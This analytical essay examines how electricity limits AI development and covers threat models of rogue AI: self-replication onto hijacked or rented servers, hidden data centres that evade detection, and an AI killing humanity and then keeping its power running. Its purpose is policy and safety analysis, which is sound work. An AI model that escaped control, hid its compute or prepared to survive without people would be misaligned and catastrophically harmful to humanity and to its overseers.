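Even with a tenfold error, the company could run 100,000 copies on the same 0.6 GW, equivalent to five million people working around the clock. Experiments would use almost six times as much power as the copies that design them. Dean gives experiments 35% of the company's computing in late 2027, or 3.5 GW on the same assumption.

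Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this argument more generally in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already own enough computers to run a vast number of copies. He estimated that the computing used for training could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

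His estimate assumed an enormous training run. For example, a run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations uses enough computation to operate about 300 million copies for a year if each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a common guess for the human brain's computing speed. But a run that size would occupy about 80 million H100-equivalents for a year, more than all the AI chips now in use. Dean's largest run is fifty times smaller, which reduces the result to about six million copies.

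Karnofsky's point still holds at that scale. The copies would use chips that already have a building, cooling and a power connection, so the company would not have to wait for a utility to connect them. It would only have to take the chips off other work, such as serving customers or training the next model.

### Better algorithms on chips that already have power

*AI 2027* relies on what many researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to build AI, and the resulting systems are better at improving those algorithms again. This can happen on existing chips. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI progress, and factory construction and regulation to slow its economic effects. In the scenario, research speeds up dramatically before AI has to build anything physical.

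The authors describe the speed-up with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. When the multiplier is 10, OpenBrain makes ten weeks' worth of progress in one week. They attribute about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing, which continues at its usual speed. Therefore:

overall speed-up = (1 + multiplier) ÷ 2.

With a multiplier of 10, AI progresses 5.5 times as fast as normal. If computing capacity stopped growing altogether, AI would still progress five times as fast. A complete freeze on electricity supply would therefore directly slow AI progress by less than a tenth, and by even less if the multiplier were higher.

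The indirect effect could be much larger, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. The dispute over whether a grid limit could stop a software explosion is mostly about how much adding researchers and improving their abilities can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Those who expect a bottleneck point out that experiments already take far more computing than final training runs, and that a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. If frontier models keep growing, the experiments that matter must grow with them, and a fixed supply of computing will allow fewer of them each year. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this argument. In its scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 AI researchers in September 2027 thinking at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people, yet algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster than normal because there are too few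 chips for experiments.

Those who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers waste less computing because they can choose experiments more carefully, stop failures earlier and learn more from small models. Algorithmic progress also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method cuts the computing needed to train a given model to a third, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of that kind.

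The best direct evidence is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. In their basic model the two were substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as models grow, the two became complements, and a shortage of computing would hold research back however many AI researchers a company had. Four companies are too few to settle which model is right, and the data come from before AI could do much of the research.

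### What a freeze would do to OpenBrain

Suppose the world's AI computing stopped growing at the end of 2026 for lack of power, when OpenBrain would have about 6 million H100-equivalents. The table uses Dean's figures for the share of computing that goes to experiments.

| Quarter of 2027 | Share for experiments | Experiment computing in the scenario | With the freeze | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
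| First | 14% | 1.0 million | 0.8 million | 86% |
| Second | 21% | 1.9 million | 1.3 million | 67% |
| Third | 28% | 3.4 million | 1.7 million | 50% |
| Fourth | 35% | 5.3 million | 2.1 million | 40% |

Experiment computing would still more than double during the year, because most of the growth in the scenario comes from moving chips away from other work. If algorithmic progress were strictly proportional to experiments, the third quarter's multiplier of 50 would fall to 25, and a year's worth of progress would take two weeks instead of one. The earlier losses would also add up and delay each new model, but probably by months, not years, unless useful experiments had to keep getting larger.

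The freeze is also harsher than anything grid delays could cause in 2027, because many data centres due to open that year already have their equipment and power connections.

OpenBrain could avoid even this loss by taking over other companies' chips. In the scenario, the White House considers using emergency powers to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's computing from 20% to 50%. If the world total were frozen at 40 million H100-equivalents, a 50% share would be 20 million, more than the 15 million OpenBrain has in late 2027 without a freeze.

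A company can do the same on a smaller scale by paying. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had only 10–15%. A leading company could therefore make a one-time, severalfold increase in its computing power without any new power plants.

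A national limit on power is therefore a poor way to limit one company. It would slow the industry as a whole, but the company that gained most from each chip could outbid the others.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave electricity a much larger role in his forecast. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected the power demand of the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from about 1 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 100 GW cluster would use more than 20% of American electricity production. He thought the United States had enough natural gas to power it and that regulation was the main obstacle.

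His forecast for 2026 was very good. He expected about a million H100-equivalents on 1 GW, and Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million on 1.2 GW of IT power. His later forecasts look much too high for single sites, since the largest project listed for 2028 is about 3 GW. For 2030, Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training runs to draw 4–16 GW, possibly across several sites.

Aschenbrenner also assumed that an H100-equivalent would always need about a kilowatt. Epoch AI finds that the computing at the largest site has doubled every seven months, which matches his tenfold growth every two years. But the site's power has doubled only every ten months, because chips have become more efficient. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, his cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 85 GW of IT power. If efficiency improves by 40% a year for four years, that falls to about 22 GW at the end of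 2030, or 31 GW with cooling and losses. Both figures are far more than any site under construction will have, but much less than 100 GW.

He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, when the biggest site would have only a few gigawatts, so his account of an intelligence explosion does not depend on the 100 GW cluster. That cluster matters more for the period afterwards, when AI companies would be trying to scale up both computing and industry.

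### The robots have no power budget

Dean's power forecast ends in December 2027, just before the scenario moves from software to factories. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs construction, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that a fully self-reliant robot economy would take about a year to double. By 2030 its factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps. The project mentions solar panels and possibly fusion as energy sources, but it does not say how many gigawatts the robots or factories need.

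The first stage might need little new power. AI 2027 describes AI converting existing factories, such as car plants, which already have grid connections. If each robot draws 500 watts, a year's output of 12 million robots needs 6 GW, about as much as AI data centres worldwide have been adding every few months.

New factories are harder to explain. The zones waive regulations, which would speed up permits but not increase the supply of transformers. At today's average delivery time, a large transformer ordered when the zones open in mid-2028 would arrive at the end of 2030, after almost everyone in the scenario has died. AI could shorten the wait by converting other factories to make transformers, but the scenario does not include this step or the time it would take.

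The omission becomes much larger as the robot economy grows. AI 2027 describes it becoming as large as the human economy and then having to find its own energy. The world now uses an average of about 3,700 GW of electricity. If the robot economy needed the same amount, that would be about 60 times the 62 GW that Dean budgeted for all AI data centres in 2027.

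## Rogue and copied models: how little power they need

A copy of a leading AI model can run on about 15 kilowatts (kW), roughly what a dozen American homes use, whereas a robot economy might need thousands of gigawatts. Training the model takes a power station's output, but someone who downloads or steals it does not have to train it again. The same is true of a rogue copy, meaning an AI system that runs on hardware its developer does not control and without direction from anyone authorised.

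### Training a model and running it

Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, needed about 300 MW in early 2025. Ostrovsky reports that training the final version of Grok 4 there took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The largest sites now draw several times as much power as Colossus 1 did, which few companies or governments can get. But the trained model is a file, and copying it takes almost no electricity.

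Anyone can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is close to the best closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October it scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Different words need different parameters, so the server has to keep all of them in fast memory.

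The chipmaker AMD (2026) showed that one server can do this. It loaded the previous version, Kimi K3, which is the same size, onto eight of its MI355X chips and ran a test of 1,319 maths questions. The model takes up 1.56 terabytes, about two-thirds of the chips' combined memory. AMD made no claims about speed. Northflank, a company that sells hosting, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, or eight such servers, for commercial use.

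AMD rates each of these chips at up to 1.4 kW, so eight need up to 11.2 kW, and the rest of the server brings the total to around 15 kW. (An older server with eight Nvidia H100s draws about 10 kW, but Kimi would need three such servers.) Cooling adds to this, but data centres rarely draw their full capacity, so 15 kW is a fair guess for the average draw including cooling.

The server uses about 131 megawatt-hours a year, which costs $20,000–26,000 at the 15–20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Americans typically pay. Eight comparable Nvidia chips cost about $320,000. The whole server and its share of a data centre would cost about $570,000 at the rate implied by Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates $9.0 billion for 237 MW of IT power. A year's electricity therefore costs less than 5% of that upfront cost.

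### From one server to 100,000

| Servers | Power | Similar customer | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 kW | A dozen homes | A large house's existing connection |
| 10 | 150 kW | A mid-sized commercial building | An ordinary commercial connection |
| 100 | 1.5 MW | A large hospital or hotel | Perhaps a new local transformer |
| 1,000 | 15 MW | A factory | A study of nearby lines |
| 100,000 | 1.5 GW | No existing AI site is as large | A full grid study and probably years of building |

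A new American house usually has a connection that can carry 48 kW for short periods, so the owner could run one or two of these servers in a garage if they could remove the heat. Special rules for large loads apply only at much higher levels of demand. AEP Ohio's data centre tariff starts at 25 MW, or about 1,700 servers, and the Texas law on large users starts at 75 MW, or about 5,000 servers.

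There could be many more AI agents at work than servers, because one server can handle many tasks at once. Each task needs some memory for the text it is working on. By AMD's figures, the memory left over on the Kimi server could hold six tasks with a million tokens (words or parts of words) each, or about 60 with 100,000 tokens each. Sixty agents sharing 15 kW would use 250 watts each, although they would work more slowly than one agent with the server to itself. *AI 2027* arrives at 600 watts per copy, for copies that think 50 times as fast as a human. At 250 watts each, a thousand agents would need 250 kW and a million would need 250 MW.

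### Downloaded and stolen models

Electricity hardly slows the spread of an open-weight model. Anyone who can afford the server can almost certainly power it, and the chips don't have to be American. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own systems. If Huawei's chips need 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, as they do at its Horinger site, Huawei hardware equivalent to one server would draw about 38 kW, no more than a small shop might use.

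Smaller models need even less power, but they are less capable. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, compared several models on 64 real coding tasks. A model that fits on one chip solved about a third of the tasks, while a leading commercial model solved 40 of the 64. The largest open-weight model did as well as the commercial one, but needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The one-chip model therefore solved about half as many tasks as the largest open-weight model, using roughly a tenth of the power.

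A cap on power for new data centres would not affect people who run an open-weight model on a server they already have. It would limit a company that wanted to offer the same model to hundreds of millions of users, because that company would need as much power as any other large AI company. A cap would therefore slow the commercial use of open-weight models much more than their spread to small groups, which is mostly what worries people about proliferation.

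Stolen models would also need little power, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how large the best closed models are. If one takes up 10 terabytes, six times as much as Kimi, it would fit on 20 H100 servers, which draw about 200 kW. A thief could copy it in 22 hours over an ordinary business internet connection of one gigabit per second. Security staff are much more likely to notice the copying than a utility is to notice the electricity use.

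Stealing a model saves the thief the power needed to train it. A government with 100 MW to spare could run about 6,700 servers that can each run a Kimi-sized model, enough for 400,000 agents. To keep up with the company it stole from, it would also have to run experiments and train new models, and the leading companies have gigawatts for that work. A power shortage would therefore affect a thief who wants to compete at the frontier, but not one who only wants to use the stolen model for hacking or weapons research.

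### Rogue copies

Published accounts of rogue AI usually describe it as running in other people's buildings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that spreads copies of itself across "scattered datacenters" and uses stolen funds for larger projects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the abilities this would require: earning money, obtaining computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures. The list comes partly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

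In November 2024, METR described a rogue replication threat model in which a population of AI copies might grow to thousands or even millions. The copies could pay for chips with the proceeds of crime, buy or rent them through shell companies and human helpers, and spread them over many small hidden clusters. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication, and suggested that a 5% share of business email scams could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

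That income is enough to estimate how much power the copies would use. According to Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), two rented H100s cost $5–8 an hour. At that price, $300 million would rent between 1,100 and 1,700 eight-chip servers for a year, and they would draw 11–17 MW. This is as much power as a factory uses, but it would be spread over many data centres whose owners already have grid connections, so the rogue system would never deal with a utility. At typical grid prices, electricity makes up only 3–5% of the rent.

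The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of the separate steps an AI agent would take to copy itself: opening a cloud account, passing an identity check with a fake photograph, copying a model's weights to another server, and setting up copies that can do the same. None of these tests involves finding electricity, because the computer's owner has already arranged it.

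Palisade tested whether AI models could copy themselves onto hijacked computers. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself across four machines on three continents, using a different security flaw each time. It needs only one A100, an older Nvidia chip that draws about as much power as a desktop computer. In Palisade's simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 could produce 13,000 copies in 12 hours under ideal conditions. But Live in the Future notes that Palisade called this figure an upper limit, told the agents to replicate, and gave them vulnerable target machines with suitable chips. If each of the 13,000 copies took over a 15 kW server, together they would use 195 MW, more than many data centres, but the victims would supply all of it.

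A hijacker would run out of suitable computers long before running out of power. The newsletter Import AI (2025) points out that most computers have no chip powerful enough to run a language model, which limits malware that runs one to high-end workstations and some new PCs. Servers in AI data centres are better targets, but their owners want to use them. Running 100,000 Kimi servers would take 800,000 advanced chips, and the owners would probably notice the lost computing before anyone noticed the power. In a 300 MW data centre, 100 hijacked servers would account for just 0.5% of the load, and would hardly increase it if they had already been busy.

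A cap on electricity might make it harder for rogue copies to rent servers, because powered chips would become scarce and rents would rise. If rents doubled, the same criminal income would pay for half as many servers. Copies running on hijacked machines would be unaffected. Electricity supply could stop a rogue population from growing only once the population needed its own data centres, each drawing tens of megawatts. It would then have to sign contracts, put up collateral and wait in the same queues as everyone else, or find its own generators.

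### What illegal cryptocurrency mines show

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest real example of hidden computing. They run specialised chips around the clock, as a hidden AI cluster would, and many steal their electricity by bypassing the meter. In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry said the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost 4.6 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) to this theft from 2020 to August 2025. Over that period the authorities identified 13,827 premises where people were mining with stolen power.

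At about 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a typical commercial price, the stolen electricity comes to about 10 TWh, or an average of roughly 200 MW. That is 15 kW per premises, the same as one Kimi server. (Most mines probably ran for only part of the period, so a typical one must have drawn more than this while operating.) Thousands of hidden sites can therefore together draw as much power as a large data centre for years.

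The utility looked for mines by comparing how much electricity entered a neighbourhood with how much customers paid for, and search teams used drones with heat cameras. They found mines at an average of more than 2,400 premises a year. Nobody knows how many they missed, but the searches did not end the mining.

A hidden AI cluster would be harder to find this way. Miners steal electricity because it is their main running cost, and the gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity paid for reveals the theft. Electricity is a small part of an AI server's cost, so its operator could pay the bill. To the utility, the site would look like any other small business with a steady load.

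Legal cryptocurrency mines could hide much larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10 GW and individual sites of up to 500 MW. A steady load of tens of megawatts therefore doesn't prove that a site is running AI, and neither does heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an infrared image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows where heat escapes from a mine in Rockdale, Texas, probably a 700 MW site. Such an image can show that a building uses a lot of power, but inspectors would still have to find out what the power is used for.

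### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre must be to no longer stand out from other buildings, because they wanted to know whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They assumed that each H100-equivalent uses about 1 kW.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
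| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, on an unusually small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost none |

The main evidence for the 10 MW line is a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, so the true line could be lower. It could also be higher in practice. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's public map leaves out many data centres under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of AI computing. Most of those sites are not hidden, but nobody has looked closely enough to list them.

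These estimates also assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They get a rough upper limit from sales data, which leave about a million AI chips that researchers cannot trace to an owner.

Many running copies could be hidden below the 10 MW line. A site just under it could hold about 660 Kimi servers and 40,000 agents, and a rogue population would have no reason to use only one site. Training a frontier model in secret is much harder because it takes much more power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses Nvidia's datasheet to estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150–200 MW, allowing for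 more networking and newer chips.

Teague and colleagues considered whether a government could hide a cluster that size on the seabed. Seawater would cool it well, and existing undersea cables can carry far more power than it would need. Satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs are the main difficulty. Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and people would have to do many repairs in person. The ships that build and service the site would also be easy to see. Teague and colleagues therefore think a site underground, or disguised as a factory, is more likely.

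Hidden sites are much better suited to running copies of a model than to training one, because server failures disrupt training more. When a server fails during a training run, the whole cluster may have to stop and restart from its last saved state. A failed server that runs one copy of a model affects only that copy.

### Grid connections as a safety lever

Some people concerned about AI risk want to use access to electricity to oversee AI. Before connecting to the grid, a large data centre would have to disclose its main customers and whether it will train or run frontier models. Independent auditors would check the answers. The utility could then give safer sites faster or firmer connections, and the government could order the utility to cut a site's power in an emergency.

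Parts of this already exist for other purposes. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners with 50 kW or more. A customer who gave another purpose faces different charges if Hydro-Québec discovers within five years of connection that they are mining. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kW to report their energy use every year. The Texas pause of August 2026 shows that a government can use grid connections to halt data centre projects quickly.

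Controls on electricity supply would work best on the companies that train frontier models, because they need hundreds of megawatts in known places for years. The controls might delay a dangerous training run or give regulators early warning of one, but they would do little about copied models. A limit of 50 kW would cover any site with four Kimi servers, but a utility could enforce it only if customers told the truth about how they use power or inspectors visited. Inspectors could not visit every supermarket and cold store with a similar load.

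Even at large sites, three things weaken the method:

- **On-site generation.** A data centre with its own turbines needs no permission from a utility. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could also power a secret training cluster without using the grid. Regulators would have to monitor gas supplies and air permits too.
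- **Mixed use.** A meter shows how much power a building uses, not which programs are running. A rogue copy or a secret project may share a data centre with hospitals and banks, and cutting the power would shut them all down. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors check building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.
- **Better chips and models.** At 10 MW, a site with H100s has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With Nvidia's Rubin chips it could have 32,000–64,000, depending on how far the company's efficiency claims hold up. Better algorithms also let a smaller model do the same work, so any limit set in megawatts would have to fall every year to cover the same abilities.

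One draft treaty would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Those 16 chips draw about 20 kW, roughly as much as 17 homes, so no utility could pick them out by their electricity use. Enforcing a limit that low would depend on tracking chips from the factory. Chips are easier to track than electricity, which anyone with a generator can make, because one company makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

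## Sudden human extinction: who keeps the power plants running

Rogue copies of a model can run on little electricity because they use machines whose owners already have a supply. In the most dramatic accounts of AI takeover, those owners die along with everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a far more intelligent system would look at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

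Yudkowsky's main example of how an AI could cause human extinction does include a source of energy. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. They assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, drift around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. An AI with this technology could probably build solar-powered computers too, so it would not need a grid. But nobody has made anything like these machines, and without them, an AI that killed everyone would have to keep its existing chips running.

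### Heninger's argument

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that it could not. If everyone suddenly died in a world like today's, he thinks the AI would probably doom itself. His argument has six premises:

1. AI runs on electricity from an external grid.
2. People run the power plants. Parts keep breaking, and other people make the replacements.
3. AI chips last about five to seven years, so the AI would soon need new ones.
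4. Chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step, in different parts of the world.
5. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. They pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.
6. The AI has long-term goals, so it needs to survive.

An AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but Heninger argues that it could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them, and that killing everyone first would be a reckless gamble. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but the AI would also need skill, since most people have such hands and cannot make a chip. Heninger thinks people would probably notice if the AI practised first, because an AI running its own grid is much easier to detect than an AI lying about its goals.

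The AI could also persuade or force skilled people to work for it until it had learned their jobs. Heninger thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, in many countries, to cooperate. Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, though he grants that some humans commit murder-suicide.

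His answer about practice is the weakest. Companies want AI to run factories and power plants, so an AI that was learning to do without people would look like an ordinary commercial success. His answer about survival is also incomplete. An AI told to minimise future human-caused global warming could do so by killing everyone, and it would still achieve its goal if its own power then failed. Dependence on the grid deters only an AI that must keep running to achieve its goal and correctly judges what it needs to keep running.

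### How long the grid would run by itself

The large generators on a grid turn in step, producing current that alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in most other places. When customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When they use less, it rises. Governors correct each generator within seconds, and a central computer adjusts selected plants every few seconds, both without human help. But people decide which plants to start and stop over the following hours, and they deal with faults that the software cannot fix. If the frequency moves too far, relays disconnect customers and eventually plants to protect the equipment. The remaining plants then have to replace the lost power, so a small fault can turn into a regional blackout.

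Demand can change a good deal without causing a blackout if operators are there to respond. During the lockdowns of April 2020, peak demand in PJM was 8–9% lower than the operator expected (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*). To protect its control-room staff, National Grid, which serves the northeastern United States, had 200 workers live at a secret location for a month, mostly in recreational vehicles, and then replaced them with another 200. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) warns that without such planning a utility could run out of operators in a few weeks, because one infection can put a whole shift in quarantine.

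Una's answer to a reader's question, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, gives the most detailed estimate of how long power plants would run unattended. Una drew on many months in power-plant control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators and gas experts. The figures date from about 2004 and cover the United States and Canada.

| Plant | With nobody there | With staff but no new fuel | What stops it |
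|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many stop within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months at reduced output | Empty coal bunkers and unanswered alarms |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Until the pipeline loses pressure | Little or no gas stored on site |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more | Faults at first, then refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out | Equipment failure |

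Coal plants would stop first, because bulldozers have to push coal onto the conveyors and the bunkers hold only about 8 to 24 hours' supply. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Nuclear plants have plenty of fuel, but Mulhall and colleagues note that each one needs hundreds of specialists to refuel it every 18–24 months.

Many plants would stop sooner than the table suggests, because the grid would fail first and most plants shut down when they lose their connection to it. Una expected scattered blackouts within 4–6 hours and no power almost anywhere within 24, except in a few places near dams. Large grids can fail quickly even with operators at work. The blackout of August 2003 shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how a winter storm in February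 2021 raised demand in Texas while freezing equipment at power plants, so the state had to disconnect customers to bring demand down to supply.

Una's timings are one engineer's guesses, but better evidence is scarce. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) found that almost all research on grid resilience deals with weather or cyberattacks, and very little with the loss of staff. Coal produced half of American electricity when Una wrote and produces far less now, so fewer plants would stop in the first day. But gas has replaced much of it, and gas pipelines would lose pressure within days. A continental grid today would probably run for one to three days, and it would be surprising if much of it lasted longer than a week.

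The writer Gwern Branwen thinks people exaggerate this problem for an AI, and expects nuclear and hydroelectric plants to run by themselves for weeks or months. That is plausible for some dams, but the nuclear operators Una asked expected a week at most. Branwen argues more convincingly that an AI would not simply let the grid crash. It could take over the control systems, disconnect homes and factories, and save the remaining power for itself. AI data centres probably use about 2% of American electricity, so the AI could cut off the other 98% of demand. A dam with a data centre nearby might then keep running for months, but a coal plant would still need someone to move the coal with a bulldozer.

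If the whole grid did lose power, restarting it would be very hard. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), a paper on recovering from cyberattacks, points out that the grid cannot restart without a communications network, which itself needs power. Even with people to do the work, restarting after a cyberattack could take days or weeks, and backup generators at important sites could break down or run out of fuel in that time. An AI would have to do the same work with nobody to drive to a substation.

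### A data centre with its own power

Data centres that generate their own electricity do not need the grid, but most of those now being built would still stop within days. The turbines at Memphis and Abilene burn gas from pipelines, as would most of the on-site plants that developers have proposed. Backup diesel generators need fuel deliveries, and they wear out. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that a new generator would last 1.1 to 3.4 years if it ran continuously.

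Solar panels and batteries are the exception. The figures in the table are based on 5 GW of panels for each gigawatt of constant power, and enough batteries to supply that gigawatt for 16 hours. Each server can run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Site | Average power | Solar panels | Area | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 15 kW | 75 kW | 1,500 square metres | 240 kWh |
| 1,000 servers | 15 MW | 75 MW | 1.5 square kilometres | 240 MWh |
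| A large data centre | 1 GW | 5 GW | 100 square kilometres | 16,000 MWh |

The batteries for one server would store about as much energy as those of four electric cars, and 1,000 servers could run about 60,000 agents. Cloudy weeks would matter less to the AI than to a company with paying customers, because the AI could switch off most of its servers until the sun returned. Most solar farms shut down automatically when the grid does, so the AI would need someone to change the wiring or settings before everyone died, or a robot to do it afterwards.

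Solar panels can work for 30 years. Branwen thinks chips can last for decades too, particularly if nobody is using them, while Heninger gives them five to seven years. The disagreement matters little for a small site. If chips lasted six years, a site with 1,000 servers and 8,000 chips would need about 1,300 replacements a year. A warehouse with 100,000 spare chips would supply it for 75 years, assuming they did not deteriorate in storage.

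Repairs would be harder. At the failure rate Meta had when it trained Llama 3, a site with 8,000 chips would have nearly four interruptions a day. Some need only a restart, but others need somebody to replace a part. Fans, pumps, batteries and power electronics also wear out sooner than solar panels. A sealed site with no robots might run for months, with fewer working servers each week, but not indefinitely.

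### Rebuilding from a few chips and robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could recover from a very small start. He imagines everyone dead except for one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They can also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts. Houses and data centres would contain hundreds of millions of usable chips, so the AI would have a long time to learn how to make new ones.

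The AI could also make chips in ways that no company would choose, such as drawing the patterns with electron beams. These beams can draw finer patterns than the light-based machines that factories use today, and Byrnes says the equipment is far easier to build. But the process is so slow that a company would need warehouses covering square kilometres to match a normal factory's output. An AI with no competitors or deadline could accept the slow pace.

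Critics reply that modern industry would decay within weeks or months because it depends on long supply chains. A power plant needs replacement parts from factories, and those factories need electricity, materials and transport. One critic thought that an AI that had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. But when Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario had its own solar panels, the critic agreed that it could eventually rebuild, though slowly. The critic was right that the industrial system would stop, but it would leave behind many durable machines, as Byrnes argued.

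The AI's recovery would then depend mostly on its robots. If the average robot broke down before it had repaired or replaced at least one other, their number would fall to zero, however intelligent the AI was. Byrnes notes that students have built $20,000 robots that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. Replacing a worn joint in another robot with parts from a scrapped car is much harder, and two robots would have to keep succeeding at such repairs for years, when a single accident could end the attempt. His assumption that one chip is enough is also optimistic by today's standards, since Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about eight.

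An AI that had time to prepare could greatly improve its chances. If it handled purchasing for a company, it could order solar panels, batteries, spare chips and robots for reasons that sounded normal. It could also keep improving its own software so that the surviving chips could do more. But the more it prepared, the less the event would resemble Yudkowsky's image of a sudden end to a world like today's.

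### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defined "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI that could only survive on leftover chips would not count. A self-sufficient AI could kill everyone without destroying itself.

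Such a population would first need robots to maintain its buildings and power supply. It could run some more copies by making its software more efficient, but further growth would require more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods, the population would also have to replace scarce materials and survive rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage a grid.

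The definition depends on what AI is already doing as well as on what it could do. If AI became able to run power plants but people still did the work, the robots might not be in place when everyone died. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She expects companies to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

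That seems too optimistic for electricity. Utilities are heavily regulated and slow to change, and new transformers and transmission lines take years. However, a self-sufficient AI would not need the whole grid, and AI companies could own the plants and lines it needed.

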